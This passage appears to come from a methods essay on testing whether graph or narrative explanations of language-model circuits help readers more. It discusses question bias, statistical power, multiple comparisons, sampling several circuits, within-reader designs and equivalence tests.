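Suppose the two questions had been "*Texas* is inactive. Which groups can still activate *say Austin*?" and the same question with *say a capital* inactive. Graph readers might again get 88% right and narrative readers 50%, as on the arrow questions. The conclusion should be different, though, because these questions are about the circuit. Graph readers may do better on them because the drawing shows every input to *say Austin* in one place, and deleting the questions would hide this real benefit of the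 graph.

Test designers face the same decision. *Checking Equity* describes a Czech entrance exam for medical school in which women did better than men on a question about childhood illnesses, apparently because women spend more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses. In *Is Difference in Measurement Outcome between Groups Differential Responding, Bias or Disparity?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2017) likewise separate DIF from bias and from "impact", a true difference between groups. They cite the view that DIF alone doesn't prove bias.

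For a circuit, the deciding question is whether someone who wanted to use the explanation would need the answer, whichever format they had read. People who haven't seen the results should make that judgement, because it is easy to find reasons to drop a question that helped the wrong side. Some further evidence can help them:

- Researchers can give half of each group a neutrally worded version of the question. If the advantage disappears, it came from the wording.
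- They can compare written and drawn answers. An advantage that exists only when readers draw is more likely to come from the way of answering.
- They can look for the same pattern in other questions of that type and in other circuits. If graph readers do better whenever they have to find all the inputs to a group, one oddly worded question can't be the reason.

Gilbert and colleagues found that in 24 trials of antidepressants, with 5,313 patients, the effect varied a lot between the 17 items of a depression scale. It was systematically larger on six items that researchers already used as a separate measure of severity. Averaging all 17 items would hide this pattern.

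If a benefit is limited to one type of question, its effect on the total score depends on how many questions of that type the test contains. In the example, two of the eight questions were of this type, which gave graph readers a lead of 0.76 marks. Four would have given them a lead of 1.52. It is better for researchers to report each type separately, using types they chose before the study.

The simple averages should appear beside the results of any statistical model. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) describes a simulation in which a model that assumes the same effect for everyone gave substantially biased estimates when the effect varied even mildly between people. This matters here because a graph surely helps some readers more than others.

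### How many readers

Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference if one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. For two separate groups, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.4, n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.16 = 98. Brysbaert rounds this to 100.

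Graph, narrative and combined formats make three pairs to compare, and each comparison adds to the risk of a false positive. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by three. This raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 and the number of readers needed to about 131 per group.

| True difference (d) | Readers per group, one comparison | Readers per group, three comparisons |
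|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 523 |
| 0.4 | 98 | 131 |
| 0.6 | 44 | 58 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 33 |

With 131 readers per group, each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference, but the chance that all of them do is lower. In Brysbaert's simulations, recovering the whole pattern takes 145 readers per group if two formats are equally good and the third is worse by 0.4, and 580 if the formats are evenly spaced, with 0.2 between neighbours. A study that also tests people a week later needs extra recruits. If one in five doesn't return, researchers have to start with 164 per group to finish with 131.

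### What 18 readers can show

Studies of interpretability tools are often much smaller. A study with two groups of nine readers has 80% power only for differences of about d = 1.4 or more. If the true difference is 0.4, the study has about a one in eight chance of detecting it. With groups this small, a result is significant only if the observed difference is at least 1.0, so a study that did get a significant result would report an effect more than twice as large as the real one.

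Eidt and Feldhus looked for a correlation between experience and comprehension in 18 users. A study of that size has 80% power only for correlations above about 0.6. They observed a correlation of 0.30. If that were the true value, they would have had roughly a 22% chance of a significant result, and would have needed about 85 users to have an 80% chance.

### Why one circuit is not enough

If 1,000 people studied the Dallas circuit and those with the graph did clearly better, we would know a great deal about how to present that circuit, but the result may not hold for others. For example, the narrative might work better for a circuit with 30 links and no shortcut.

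The psychologist Herbert Clark warned in 1973 that language researchers made this kind of mistake when they tested a few words and drew conclusions about words in general. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny show how to treat both participants and materials as samples in the same analysis, and how biased the results can be when researchers ignore either. Wolsiefer notes that if an analysis ignores the variation between materials, its results apply to new people only if they see exactly the same materials. The remedy, which Wells (1999) calls stimulus sampling, is to use several instances of a category whenever they might differ.

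Extra readers can't make up for missing circuits. Suppose that graphs lead by d = 0.4 on average, but that this lead varies between circuits with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each reader studies one circuit, and each circuit has equally many readers. The uncertainty in the average lead then has two parts:

variance = 2 / n + 0.3² / number of circuits

Adding readers shrinks only the first part. To reach 80% power, the variance has to be no more than (0.4 / 2.8)² = 0.0204.

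| Circuits | Readers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 4 | No number is enough |
| 10 | About 175 |
| 20 | About 126 |
| 40 | About 110 |

The 0.3 is invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much a format's benefit varies between circuits. If the true value is smaller, fewer circuits would be enough. The choice of circuits also matters, because published circuits are mostly the ones that came out clearly. A sample of them will contain too few of the tangled graphs that engineers also have to read.

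The questions are a sample, just as the readers are. In simulations by Gilbert and colleagues, analyses that ignored how an effect varies between questions underestimated the standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty, by as much as 50%.

### Letting each reader see several formats

If every reader studies one circuit as a graph and another as a narrative, differences in reading skill or experience largely cancel out, because each reader is compared with themselves. Brysbaert puts the number of readers needed to detect an effect of d = 0.4 at 52 in total, compared with 200 for two separate groups. For the figure of 52, d is the average difference between a reader's two scores divided by the standard deviation of those differences. This equals the ordinary d only if readers' scores on the two formats correlate at 0.5. If the correlation is only 0.2, detecting an ordinary d of 0.4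 takes about 80 readers.

The drawback is that people learn from the first explanation they see. Someone who has just seen the Dallas graph knows that circuits can have shortcuts and what the test will ask. They may also picture a graph when they read the next narrative. Having half the readers start with each format balances the general practice, but not an effect that works in only one direction. If seeing a graph helps people read narratives but not the reverse, the narrative scores will rise and the formats will look more alike than they are.

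Researchers can avoid this by comparing only the first circuit each reader studied. But with 52 readers, that leaves 26 per format, which is only enough to detect a difference of about 0.8. A design with separate groups is safer when the aim is to compare formats. Having each reader study several circuits in the same format is much less of a problem, and it makes each reader's score more reliable.

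### Showing that two formats are equally good

A non-significant result doesn't show that the formats are equal, because a study with too few readers will usually miss a real difference. To support a claim of equality, researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, for example d = 0.2, which is 0.4 marks out of eight if the standard deviation is 2 marks. They then run an equivalence test, which tests whether the true difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The formats count as equivalent at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference falls between those limits.

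| Readers per group | Observed d | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | −0.68 to 0.88 | Almost anything is possible |
| 98 | 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.34 | Neither a difference nor equivalence |
| 430 | 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | Equivalent |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.19 | A significant difference, but too small to matter |

According to Brysbaert, it takes 430 readers per group to have an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within ±0.2 when the formats really are equal. That is more than four times as many as it takes to find a difference of 0.4, so a study large enough to detect a useful advantage is usually too small to show that there is none. To show that a correlation is within ±0.1 of zero, he gives a figure of 860 people. A study like Eidt and Feldhus's would need about that many people, and harder questions, to show that experience makes almost no difference to comprehension.
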